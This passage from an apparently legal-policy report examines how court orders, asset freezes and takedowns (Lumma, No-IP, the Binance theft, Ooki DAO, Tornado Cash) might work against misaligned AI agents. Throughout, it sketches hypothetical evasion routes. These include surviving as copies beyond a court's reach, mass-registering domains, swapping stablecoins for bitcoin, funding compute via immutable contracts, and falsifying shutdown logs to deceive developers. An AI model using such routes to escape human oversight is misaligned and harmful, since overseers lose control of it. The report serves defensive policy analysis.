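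Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, recovered faster. Its developer rented it to other criminals. Microsoft sued in Atlanta on 13 May 2025 and had a sealed order within five days, judging by the dates in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court* (2025). The temporary restraining order required third parties that controlled Lumma's domains to hand them to Microsoft, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Lumma Seizure* (2025).

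The operation against Lumma Stealer covered about 2,300 domains. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that the Justice Department seized Lumma's central command structure, while European and Japanese cybercrime agencies arranged the suspension of servers in their regions. Microsoft had identified more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to 16 May.

Lumma began to rebuild within weeks. The number of accounts it targeted among customers of the security company Trend Micro (2025) dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. Activity fell more sharply that autumn, after someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Many of Lumma's customers moved to rival products, but Trend Micro (2025) later reported that activity rose again from the week of 20 October. Exposure seems to have hurt the business more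 than the loss of 2,300 domains, perhaps because customers no longer trusted Lumma.

Microsoft's case against RaccoonO365, a service for stealing Microsoft passwords, followed a similar timetable. Criminals had used the service since at least July 2024. Microsoft sued in late August 2025, and in early September the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare took down hundreds of the service's domains and accounts (Cloudflare, 2025). Microsoft put the total at 338 websites. It's unclear how much of the activity resumed.

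| Case | Before the lawsuit | From lawsuit to first order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | Months of investigation | Same day | Silent six months later |
| Coreflood | Researchers had studied it by 2008 | One day | US beacons down nearly 90 percent in ten days |
| Lumma Stealer | Two months of counting infections | Within five days | Targeting back to normal by July |

In each of these cases, the court took up very little of the total time. Lumma had been on sale for more than two years, and its infections had been counted for two months, before the case reached a judge. Signing the order within an hour would have saved at most a few days. Some of the time before the lawsuit was useful, because investigators needed it to find out which domains to list. An order that missed half of them would have left Lumma's operators with a working network.

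Lumma and TrickBot recovered because the court orders removed their infrastructure but left the software and its operators in place. A misaligned AI could recover in the same way if a copy survived on a computer outside the court's reach.

### Cases that already involved AI

Two of the recent cases concern people who misused AI. In one, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's generative AI services, bypassed the safety limits and sold access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without consent. Microsoft noticed the abuse in July 2024 and sued ten John Does in Virginia about five months later, in December.

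The court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the scheme and gather evidence about who was behind it. Microsoft said that the seizure led members of the group to blame one another, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft did not need a court order to cancel the stolen keys, because the AI service was its own.

Google's case against a China-based group it calls the Outsider Enterprise was much larger. The group rented out kits for phishing, which tricks people into entering passwords or card details on fake websites. Victims received texts about missed parcels or unpaid road tolls. The group gave customers step-by-step instructions for making the fake sites with Google's Gemini and other AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*.

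eWeek's *Google Lawsuit* reports that Google linked the group to 9,000 fake websites and to 2.5 million texts sent to Android users in two weeks. Google sued in New York on 12 June. That month it won an order barring the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. The ban on Gemini probably changed little, since Google could already close Gemini accounts. The order could matter more for other companies' AI tools, if those companies can tell which users belong to the group.

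At almost the same time, the FBI seized the group's main administrative servers, an online shop, thousands of domains and about $100,000 from payment wallets. The FBI estimated the losses at $1.9 billion, but Outsider's customers presumably took most of that money, so it could not all have been in Outsider's wallets. The service had been running since July 2023, and an order in June 2026 could protect only future victims.

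The security company Group-IB (2026) linked more than 700 new domains to Outsider after the takedown, compared with more than 10,000 before it. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Group-IB found the new domains within about a month and gives no starting date for the older count. If the 10,000 had accumulated over six months, the earlier rate would have been about 1,700 a month, and the group's customers would have continued at roughly 40 percent of that rate.

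The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, doubted that the lawsuit would have any effect. Google conceded in its announcement, *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, that "Litigation alone won't end this", and described its work with three phone companies to block the scam texts.

### When the defendant replaces what the court removes

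In a botnet takedown, the defendant often keeps adding new domains, whereas the time budget at the start of this report assumes that what is at risk is a fixed amount that runs down. If the defendant registers *n* new domains a day and each works for *d* days before someone disables it, about *n* × *d* domains are working at any moment.

Outsider's 700 new domains in a month average about 23 a day. If Google needed a new court order for each batch and each domain survived for 14 days (a hypothetical figure), about 330 would be working at any time. If each domain survived for only two days, about 47 would be working.

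In the Lumma case, Microsoft hoped that the judge would eventually appoint a monitor who could quickly approve the seizure of new domains, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. A monitor spares the plaintiff most of the wait for the judge after the first order, but someone still has to find each new domain and show that it belongs to the defendant.

A fast AI could make up the difference by increasing *n*. Agents that registered 10,000 domains a day would have 20,000 working even if each were disabled two days after registration, so disabling individual domains is a poor way to stop them. An order would be more effective against something they cannot replace in seconds, such as a large block of computing power or a bank account that took weeks to open. Registries could also limit how many domains an unverified customer can buy.

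### No-IP and the danger to innocent users

Judges can grant these orders quickly partly because nobody is present to argue against them, which worried critics from the start. The Domains' *Microsoft gets hundreds of domains shut down by a federal court* (2010) included the complaint that the sealed Waledac filing had removed the presumption of innocence. The writer also doubted that a judge would read the hundreds of pages Microsoft filed on the first day. That doubt was reasonable because the judge signed the same day, even though Microsoft turned out to have the right target.

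No-IP, a company in Nevada, gave customers fixed web addresses for home computers and small servers whose underlying internet addresses kept changing. Some customers used the service to control malware. In June 2014, after a hearing that No-IP did not know about, a federal court in Nevada granted Microsoft a sealed order that sent traffic for No-IP's domains to Microsoft's servers (Boing Boing, *How Microsoft hacked trademark*, 2014).

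Microsoft meant to block only the malicious addresses, but its servers failed to let other traffic through, and thousands of legitimate sites went offline. But No-IP said the outage affected about four million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. On 9 July the two companies settled, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

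Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) objected that the judge had allowed the seizure without notice. The usual reason for secrecy, that people might flee if warned, applied to those behind the malware but only weakly to No-IP, an established business with an address and a telephone. No-IP said Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious addresses. The judge could have let Microsoft notify No-IP in confidence and ordered No-IP to block the addresses itself, which would have kept the traffic on servers built to handle it.

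Defenders of these lawsuits argue that waiting for a better system leaves victims exposed. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* argues that courts have shown they can use these powers without violating due process, the right to fair procedure. Rule 65's usual safeguards also apply, including the 14-day limit, the security requirement and the chance to have the order dissolved.

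These safeguards work best for a company like No-IP that notices the order at once and can afford a lawyer. They do less to test the evidence against anonymous defendants, who almost never appear in court. In November 2025, Google sought a preliminary injunction against Lighthouse, another phishing operation. Judge Victor Marrero asked whether Google had heard from any defendant, and its lawyer said Google had served the papers but had no other contact, according to Inner City Press (2025). The lawyer reported that about 2,100 of some 2,500 domains were already down, and Marrero granted the injunction at the hearing.

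Plaintiffs in such cases often send notice by email or post it on a website. In February 2026 another Manhattan judge accepted electronic notice to a group in China, although an appeals court had required service by mail in an unrelated case (Brush (2026), in *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight*). Electronic notice keeps the procedure fast, but it does not bring the defendants into court to argue their side.

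When no defendant appears, the protection of innocent users depends mostly on how narrowly the judge writes the order. The Coreflood case is a good model. The substitute servers sent the stop command only to computers in the United States and did not receive the contents of anyone's files. The government also promised to delete the program only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

A judge dealing with misaligned agents at a large cloud provider would have even more reason to be careful, because its other customers might include hospitals or banks. The judge could require the applicant to tell the provider first, under seal, and to list the accounts to block. People working for the agents might also try to use this procedure. They could accuse a group tracking the agents of running a phishing site, file several hundred pages of fabricated evidence and ask a registry to disable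 the group's domain before the group had heard of the case.

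## How courts froze assets after the Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor, according to AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). A billion dollars is much harder to replace than a botnet's domains, so freezing a misaligned AI's money could set it back further than seizing its domains.

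Private companies froze more than a third of the stolen money within an hour of the first alarm. The first publicly known court action came two weeks after the theft and covered money that companies had already frozen.

As far as anyone has shown, people carried out the theft. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the attackers used Binance's internal AI tool to reach two engineers who worked on its wallets, but Binance's investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or executed the theft on its own.

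### What a freezing order does

English judges began to grant freezing orders in 1975. Before then, they had refused to freeze a defendant's money merely because the claimant might win later. The best-known early case involved a ship called the *Mareva*, which its owners had hired out to International Bulkcarriers. The company paid two instalments and then stopped. It still had money in a London bank, and the owners feared that it would send the money abroad before they could win a judgment. The Court of Appeal ordered the company not to take the money out of the country, without hearing from it first.

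To freeze assets today, an applicant must show a good arguable case, evidence that the defendant has assets, and a real risk that the defendant will move or hide them so that a judgment goes unpaid. Being able to move money quickly does not prove that risk, so an applicant worried about a company run by fast AI agents would need evidence of dishonesty or earlier evasion. Applicants usually have such evidence in a theft case but not in a claim over an unpaid bill.

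A freezing order gives the applicant no priority over other creditors, and it normally lets the defendant keep paying lawyers, living costs and ordinary business debts. A company fronting for misaligned agents could therefore keep paying its cloud provider unless the applicant persuaded the judge to forbid those payments.

An owner whose own property has gone missing can ask for a stricter order, called a proprietary injunction, which forbids whoever holds that property to dispose of it. The DIFC Courts (2025), which serve Dubai's financial centre, quote one over $456 million, under which the defendant must not "dispose of, deal with, or diminish the value of" the money. The owner does not have to prove that the defendant is likely to hide the property, and the defendant generally cannot spend it on running a business.

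Applicants often seek both kinds of order without notifying the other side. In return, they must tell the judge every important fact, including facts that help that side, and normally promise to pay for any loss the order wrongly causes.

Judges sometimes cancel orders because the applicant failed in these duties, which has helped Binance as a defendant. In the High Court case *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023), the claimant had obtained a proprietary injunction against a Binance wallet. The wallet pooled coins from many customers, and Binance credited each customer on its own ledger, so Binance could argue that it had acquired the coins in good faith and for value. The claimant had not told the judge about defences of this kind. That omission alone justified setting the injunction aside, according to Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders*.

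A Hong Kong court also lifted an injunction against a Binance wallet because the claimant had withheld relevant facts. It refused to renew the injunction, partly because the claimant lived abroad and had not shown any assets in Hong Kong, and so might not be able to pay for losses the injunction wrongly caused. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the law firm that represented Binance in *Piroozzadeh*, the novelty of cryptocurrency disputes did not justify a lower standard.

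Freezing orders work largely through banks. A bank that knows of an order and deliberately lets money leave the account commits contempt of court, even if it is not a party to the original dispute. A careless bank risks much less. In January 2001 Barclays let about £2.3 million leave two customers' frozen accounts within hours of receiving notice. The House of Lords ruled in 2006 that the bank owed no duty of care to the applicant, the British customs authority. An applicant can therefore get an order in time and still lose the money because a bank was slow to carry it out.

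### What US federal courts can freeze

US federal courts have a narrower power to freeze assets. In the late 1990s, investment funds held about $75 million of notes from Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, a Mexican construction company. The company was running out of money and planned to hand its main remaining assets to other creditors. The funds sued in New York for payment, and a federal judge forbade the company to transfer those assets.

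In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that federal judges could use only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity used in 1789. Those courts did not restrain a debtor's unrelated property before judgment. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that courts needed a remedy suited to debtors who could now move assets abroad almost instantly. Fast AI agents would strengthen her argument, but the majority thought Congress should decide whether to create such a powerful remedy.

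The ruling concerns ordinary claims for money, so a plaintiff who claims particular property, such as stolen coins or money held in trust, can still ask for an injunction over it. Rule 64 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also lets federal courts use the attachment laws of the state where they sit to freeze a defendant's property before judgment. New York, for example, allows attachment when a defendant is hiding assets to cheat creditors, but the plaintiff must post security and the court must have jurisdiction over the property.

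Government agencies have more options. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, often gets courts to freeze assets in fraud cases. Prosecutors can get a warrant to seize the proceeds of a crime, and the government can block some assets under sanctions laws without a court order.

Suppose a company fronting for misaligned agents owes a supplier $50 million and starts moving its cash abroad. A judge in London could freeze the cash if the supplier proved that the company was trying to avoid paying. A federal judge in New York could not freeze it by injunction if the supplier only wanted its bill paid, so the supplier would have to try attachment. If the agents had instead stolen the $50 million, its owner could seek an injunction in either city, as long as the money could be traced.

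### Who froze the stolen cryptocurrency

According to Chowdhary's timeline, the Binance theft began just after 4 p.m. in New York. At 4:38 Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, suspected a theft and contacted Tether. Tether issues the largest stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Less than half an hour later, Tether and its rival Circle began freezing stolen tokens. At 5:18 Circle's chief executive announced that the company had frozen more than $800 million. About seven minutes later, Tether's chief executive announced that Tether had frozen more than $1.5 billion.

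Tether and Circle froze over $2.38 billion that day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). Binance co-founder Yi He said that Ripple had frozen roughly $200 million. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the total frozen at about $3 billion. By 3 November, Binance had revised that figure to about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of $6.34 billion.

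Freezing some of the assets took more than blocking a token. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, a major cryptocurrency network, and Arbitrum's Security Council has emergency powers over that network. The council moved stolen assets without the thieves' private key, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Time since the theft | What happened | Amount |
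|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Under an hour and a half | Tether and Circle announced freezes | Over $2.3 billion |
| 3 November | 5 days | Binance reported all freezes and interceptions so far | About $2.85 billion |
| 12 November | 14 days | The Justice Department announced a US court's permission to seize or restrain assets | Over $1.2 billion |
| 18 November | 20 days | Binance announced orders from an Abu Dhabi court | Up to $6.5 billion |
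| 23 November | 25 days | The Justice Department announced a forfeiture action | Over $1.1 billion |
| 1 December | 33 days | The Abu Dhabi court was due to decide whether to continue an injunction | Not applicable |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count the same money several times.

Companies and their partners had frozen or intercepted all of the $2.85 billion before any court action became public. A judge might have signed a sealed warrant before 3 November. But Tether and Circle froze $2.38 billion, more than four-fifths of the total, on the first day, and their first freezes came too quickly for a court to have played any part.

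The lower figure, $2.7 billion, comes from the Justice Department's announcement on 12 November. Varghese, in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, attributes that sum to Tether and Circle and says the $2.85 billion also includes freezes by Ripple and others. On the first day, Tether and Circle reported freezing only $2.38 billion. They may have frozen more later, or the counts may use different prices.

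Government officials claim a larger part in the freezes. A Secret Service official said investigators worked to identify and freeze funds "within minutes of the hack," according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Investigators may well have helped the issuers find the right wallets, but the issuers themselves had to block the tokens.

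The issuers acted without legal papers or a judge, so only detection and compliance took time. Speed mattered because the thieves could have exchanged the tokens for a currency that nobody can freeze. Suppose, hypothetically, that they had needed 24 hours to exchange all $2.38 billion at a steady rate. An order that took effect 12 hours after the theft would have saved about half the money, and an order two weeks later would have saved none.

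Earlier detection could have saved more. According to Binance's report, the attackers took control of the two engineers' access on 20 October, nine days before the theft. A faster judge would not have helped during those nine days, because nobody had yet asked for an order.

### What the courts added

The US court's permission covered money that companies had already frozen. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion as part of the $2.7 billion total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) notes that the permission does not show that the government had seized or returned every asset it covered.

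Eleven days later the department announced an action to forfeit over $1.1 billion of the same assets. Forfeiture transfers ownership to the government, which can then return the property to the victim. The same day, the department said the United States had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion in total. That is only slightly more than the $2.85 billion Binance had reported on 3 November, so the known court actions had added little to the total.

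Binance took its own case to the Abu Dhabi Global Market Courts, which serve a financial centre and apply English common law. Claimants there can seek the kind of freezing order that US federal courts cannot grant to ordinary creditors under *Grupo Mexicano*. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Justice William Stone issued a worldwide freezing order against the unidentified thieves, covering assets worth up to $6.5 billion. Binance also obtained proprietary injunctions over the stolen coins and delivery-up orders, which require whoever has the coins to hand them over.

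The order can cover at most $6.5 billion, and the court did not freeze anything close to that sum. North Korean hackers are unlikely to obey a judge in Abu Dhabi. A worldwide order also depends on foreign courts to bind firms outside the judge's jurisdiction.

The orders against companies holding frozen tokens probably had more practical effect. They cover 18 companies, including the dollar stablecoin issuers Circle and World Liberty Financial, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). Binance did not accuse these companies of wrongdoing, but they may not swap the tokens, lend them out or mix them with their own funds. Tether is not among them, and Binance is negotiating with it separately over roughly $1.5 billion. If that sum is part of the $2.85 billion, the 18 companies can hold at most about $1.35 billion of it.

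Binance said it sought the orders because issuers and exchanges wanted formal legal authority before they returned anything. An issuer can usually return stolen money by destroying the frozen tokens and creating replacements for the owner. But a company that sent $500 million to the wrong claimant might have to pay a second time, and a court order reduces that risk.

Binance's law firm, Gibson Dunn, praised the court's speed, so much of the 20 days between the theft and the announcement may have been spent on preparation, including tracing stolen assets to 26,000 wallet addresses. The court was due to decide on 1 December whether to continue the proprietary injunction. Thompson (2026) reports in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* that Binance was still using the court's orders to pursue stolen bitcoin the next day. This suggests that the judge had not lifted them.

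After the private freezes, court delay also hurt the thieves, because the tokens stayed unusable until someone persuaded the issuer or a court to release them. A misaligned AI would be in the same position if an issuer froze its stablecoins. It would need a person or company to claim them, who would have to explain where the money came from.

Private freezes can also affect innocent people. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets the issuers targeted did not belong to the hackers. Their owners lack the protections that come with a freezing order, since no judge has examined the evidence and nobody has promised to pay for a mistake. They may have to bring an ordinary lawsuit against the issuer.

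### What a court can do about bitcoin

Tether and Circle can freeze their tokens because they control the programs that record transfers. Once the issuer adds an address to a blacklist, any attempt to send tokens from that address fails, even if the sender has the right key. Bitcoin has no issuer or blacklist. Thousands of independent computers check each transaction, and the network normally accepts one signed with the correct key. A judge can forbid someone to use the key, but no company can block the coins for everyone.

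Thompson reports that the bitcoin wallets Binance targeted held about 21,543 bitcoins, worth roughly $1.3 billion at the price on 2 December. Nineteen wallets held 85 percent of the coins, so investigators can track most of the money by watching a few addresses.

The Abu Dhabi orders let Binance notify people through the blockchain, the public record of transactions. Binance sent notices in English, Korean and Chinese through bitcoin transactions to the wallets. A sender can attach a short message or link to a tiny payment, and anyone who looks up the receiving wallet can see it. The method had some precedent. In 2022, an English judge let a claimant serve court papers by sending a digital token to the wallets of unknown thieves.

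The 26,000 addresses are on a separate, constantly updated list that should help exchanges, issuers and other firms freeze stolen assets that reach them. The list covers the stolen assets generally, so the figure does not mean that Binance sent 26,000 bitcoin notices. Someone has to keep the list current because a thief can keep adding new addresses, as with a botnet's domains.

A court notice on a wallet can weaken the legal position of whoever receives the coins next, though it does not stop the coins from moving. A person who buys stolen property in good faith, for value and without knowing of the theft can sometimes keep it. Reed Smith notes that several English judgments have considered this defence for exchanges that pool customers' coins. A buyer who could have seen the notice would probably find it harder to claim not to have known of the theft.

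Courts can do more once the coins reach an exchange. In an earlier case, the High Court in London ordered the exchange Bitfinex to freeze 96 bitcoins linked to a ransomware attack and to identify who held them, according to ACAMS's *Binance told to identify suspected fraudsters in London's latest cryptocurrency case*. Courts can also order disclosure without a freeze. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency* describes an order to disclose details of Binance accounts that had received allegedly stolen funds and where the funds went next.

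The applicant still has to work out which company to name and which court has authority. In an earlier English case over thefts of more than $2.6 million, the court treated the stolen cryptocurrency as located in England because the first claimant was based there, according to Fieldfisher's *Order order Binance case enhances English courts*. The claimants could therefore apply to an English court, but Binance's opaque structure made it hard to tell which of its companies had handled the transfers.

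A judge can imprison a known person who has the key and refuses to hand over the coins, but not a misaligned AI that holds its own key. A court could still forbid exchanges and cloud providers within its jurisdiction from accepting coins from wallets named in its order. The AI would keep its bitcoin but might struggle to buy computing power with it, unless it found a supplier who did not know about the order or ignored it.

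### Why so little of the Bybit money was frozen

The same North Korean group set the previous record in February 2025, when it stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84 percent of that money, or about $54 million, had been frozen. Five days after the Binance theft, about 45 percent of the stolen money had been frozen.

The type of asset probably explains most of the gap. The Bybit thieves took mainly ether, which has no issuer who can blacklist a wallet. Much of what the Binance thieves took was in stablecoins. Even in the Bybit case, one of the few recoveries, about $43 million, involved a token whose issuer could intervene.

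Practice may also have helped, because issuers and investigators had already dealt with the Bybit theft by October 2026. But speed alone could not have raised Bybit's share to 45 percent, since no company could freeze most of what the thieves took. A misaligned AI that knew both cases would have good reason to exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether before anyone noticed a theft.

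## The case against Ooki DAO, a defendant with no registered company behind it

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members run software and control shared funds by voting with digital tokens. It may have no registered company, office or director, and its members may never learn one another's names. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in federal court in San Francisco.

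Unlike the Binance thieves, who hid from the courts, Ooki DAO had a name, a public website and a treasury. The judge still took almost three months to decide whether anyone could sue it and whether a message in a chat box counted as notice. An AI would raise the same questions, and it might have no human members behind it.

### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

Ooki's business was a trading program on the Ethereum network, built from smart contracts, which are pieces of code that carry out transactions automatically. Customers put up collateral and bet on cryptocurrency prices, partly with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX ran the program from 2019 and held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading or move customers' funds. In August 2021 the company's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed the keys to a DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use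 them. Trading and fees continued as before. The CFTC alleged that the founders handed over the keys to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

A plaintiff normally delivers the complaint to a company's officer or registered address. Ooki DAO had neither, so the CFTC sent its complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on the DAO's discussion forum. It did both on 22 September, the day it sued, and Judge William Orrick approved the method on 3 October, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*. By then someone had written on the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next, which was good evidence that the complaint had arrived.

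Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that anyone who did would have risked personal liability. But four outside groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked Orrick to reconsider his first decision. He heard them on 7 December and ruled against them on 20 December, 11 weeks after that decision.

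The outsiders argued that a DAO is a technology, and that suing it makes no more sense than suing the internet. Orrick rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys to the protocol, so it could also sue the group that was now using them.

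He then applied California's definition of an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued under its own name even if it never registered. It needs two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and fairness must require the court to recognise it. Orrick found consent because anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could sell their tokens. The outsiders pointed to rulings that street gangs fail the test because they lack a lawful purpose, but running a trading platform is lawful if the operator follows the rules. On fairness, Orrick wrote that the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible."

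At the December hearing, the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner held tokens themselves, and Orrick ordered the agency to serve them too. He did not require it to find the other token holders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) notes that he thought the online messages were likely to reach at least some of them.

Much of this reasoning would fail against a DAO run by AI agents. The outsiders never disputed that Ooki's token holders were persons. If agents held all the tokens, the group would contain no persons, so it would meet neither California's definition nor the similar federal one. Adding one human would not be enough, because a group needs at least two persons. The CFTC would have to argue that the tokens really belonged to whoever had set up the agents, and then find those people.

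### What the judgment changed

Orrick gave judgment by default on 8 June 2023, 259 days after the CFTC sued. Since the DAO had not defended itself, he took the CFTC's properly stated allegations as true. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, so the DAO could be liable. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in all. The violations were offering this kind of trading outside a registered exchange, acting as a broker without registering and failing to check who its customers were.

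The CFTC also wanted the website removed. The outsiders objected. A default judgment may not go beyond the relief requested in the complaint, because a defendant has to be able to judge what it risks by not appearing in court. Orrick decided that the complaint gave fair warning because it described the website as the public's way into the trading program. He added that removing the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

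The order to remove the website therefore does not rely on the DAO. The court's *Judgment* (2023) requires any US web host or domain registrar with actual notice to take down the pages it controls, keep its records and report any other Ooki sites to the CFTC. It sets no deadline for removal and does not extend to hosts abroad. The smart contracts also remain on Ethereum, where a skilled user, or someone who built another website, could still reach them unless the token holders used their keys to pause trading.

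The CFTC (2023) called the decision precedent-setting and a "wake-up call" for anyone using a DAO to avoid the law. A default judgment carries less weight with other judges than a contested one, though here the outsiders had argued the other side. The bigger change was probably for people whose names were known. In a separate administrative order, the CFTC held Bean and Kistner liable for the DAO's debts. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, a federal judge in another California case had meanwhile ruled, at an early stage, that anyone holding a DAO's governance tokens at the relevant time could be liable for all the harm it wrongfully caused, not just their own share.

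The case moved slowly. When the CFTC asked for judgment, it said the platform was still operating, and the court did not order a stop until it granted that judgment. Microsoft got its emergency order against Waledac's unknown operators on the day it sued, so the absence of a defendant does not explain the delay. The CFTC knew Ooki's domain from the start and could have asked for a similar order.

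### Code that nobody controls

Orrick's reasoning depended on somebody holding the keys to the software, but in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court considered software that had no keys.

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Some of its users sued. The trial judge upheld the sanctions, reasoning that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the smart contracts because the contracts earned the DAO revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

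The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property", and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them (Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)). In 2020, the developers had given up the power to alter the contracts. While the sanctions were in force, the code kept working for anyone who sent it a transaction, including North Korean hackers.

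The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* had pointed out that the ruling left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges.

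*Van Loon* probably would not protect an AI itself as long as the AI needs a data centre, because a large model runs on specialised computers whose owner can lock other people out. The ruling matters more for the AI's money. Suppose some agents put $10 million into an unchangeable contract that pays a cloud provider every month. Under the Fifth Circuit's reading of the law, the Treasury could not block the contract, and no judge could order anyone to switch it off. As with bitcoin, though, a judge could forbid the provider from accepting the payments.

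An AI model that anyone can download is harder to control. A court can order one website to delete its copy, but nobody can withdraw all the others, much as with Tornado Cash. Each running copy still needs a computer, though, so the search would shift from the software to the hardware.

### Whom an order can name when the actor is an AI

An AI cannot be a party to a lawsuit, so a court order has to name its developer, a person or company acting for it, unknown persons, or the property it uses. The right choice depends largely on what the developer knows and is willing to do.

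A cooperative developer is the easiest target for a court order, and may not need one, because it can shut down its own servers. An order still helps if the shutdown would break contracts with customers, because the developer can show that a court required it. But the developer controls only its own computers. If the agents have copied themselves elsewhere, it can help to recognise them but cannot turn them off.

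Sometimes ordering the developer to act would be useless because it is bankrupt, anonymous or in a country that ignores the court, or because it published the model years earlier. The applicant would then look for whoever rents the servers and signs the contracts. Kolt warns that it may be hard to hold a company's founder liable for what autonomous agents did on the company's behalf. An injunction avoids part of that difficulty because it concerns the founder's own future conduct. A founder who reads an order to stop paying for the agents' servers and then pays the next bill has personally disobeyed it.

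If no such person turns up, the applicant can sue John Does and ask intermediaries to act, as Microsoft did against botnets. That procedure assumes that some unknown human is responsible, which might be false. A judge would probably grant the first order anyway, since nobody could know yet. The government can also bring a forfeiture case against the property itself, as it did with the stolen Binance funds. Anyone who objects must come forward and claim the property, which an AI could do only through a human.

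The hardest case is a developer that the AI has deceived. The developer might swear in good faith that it had shut the system down, relying on logs that the system had falsified. Threatening a fine would achieve little, because the developer would believe it had already obeyed. It might even oppose the application and bring engineers to testify that nothing was wrong. A judge should therefore also name the cloud provider, whose records of power use and network traffic do not come from the AI, and let an independent expert inspect the machines.

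An order to the firm that runs the hardware could work in all of these situations if the applicant knows where the hardware is. If the developer has been deceived, locating the hardware could take longer than getting the order.

### Whether contempt can deter an AI

The threat of contempt of court works on people because they want to avoid prison and fines. An AI cannot go to prison and owns nothing in its own name, and a misaligned one might see the human a judge could jail instead as replaceable.

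The threat of prison would still make the AI's work harder. Fewer people would agree to sign its leases if the last person to do so was in prison, and those who did would charge more. The Ooki judgment similarly gave people a reason to stay away from DAOs, whatever the DAO itself did. The threat is less effective if the AI can find people who do not know whom they are working for.

The AI may also control assets it does not legally own, such as coins in a wallet, and it could lose those. But that threat gives it no reason to obey if the court would take the assets whether or not it obeyed. Someone jailed for civil contempt can usually get out by complying, but a misaligned AI could expect its developer to delete or retrain it even if it complied.

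Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects people to destroy it, because nothing worse is left to threaten. They propose giving AIs something they would want to keep, namely the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully damage them, much as companies can. A court could then take some of an AI's money for a small offence, or bar it from certain kinds of business for a larger one.

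They support this with a simple game. People and an AI can each attack or leave the other alone. The payoffs are invented units:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
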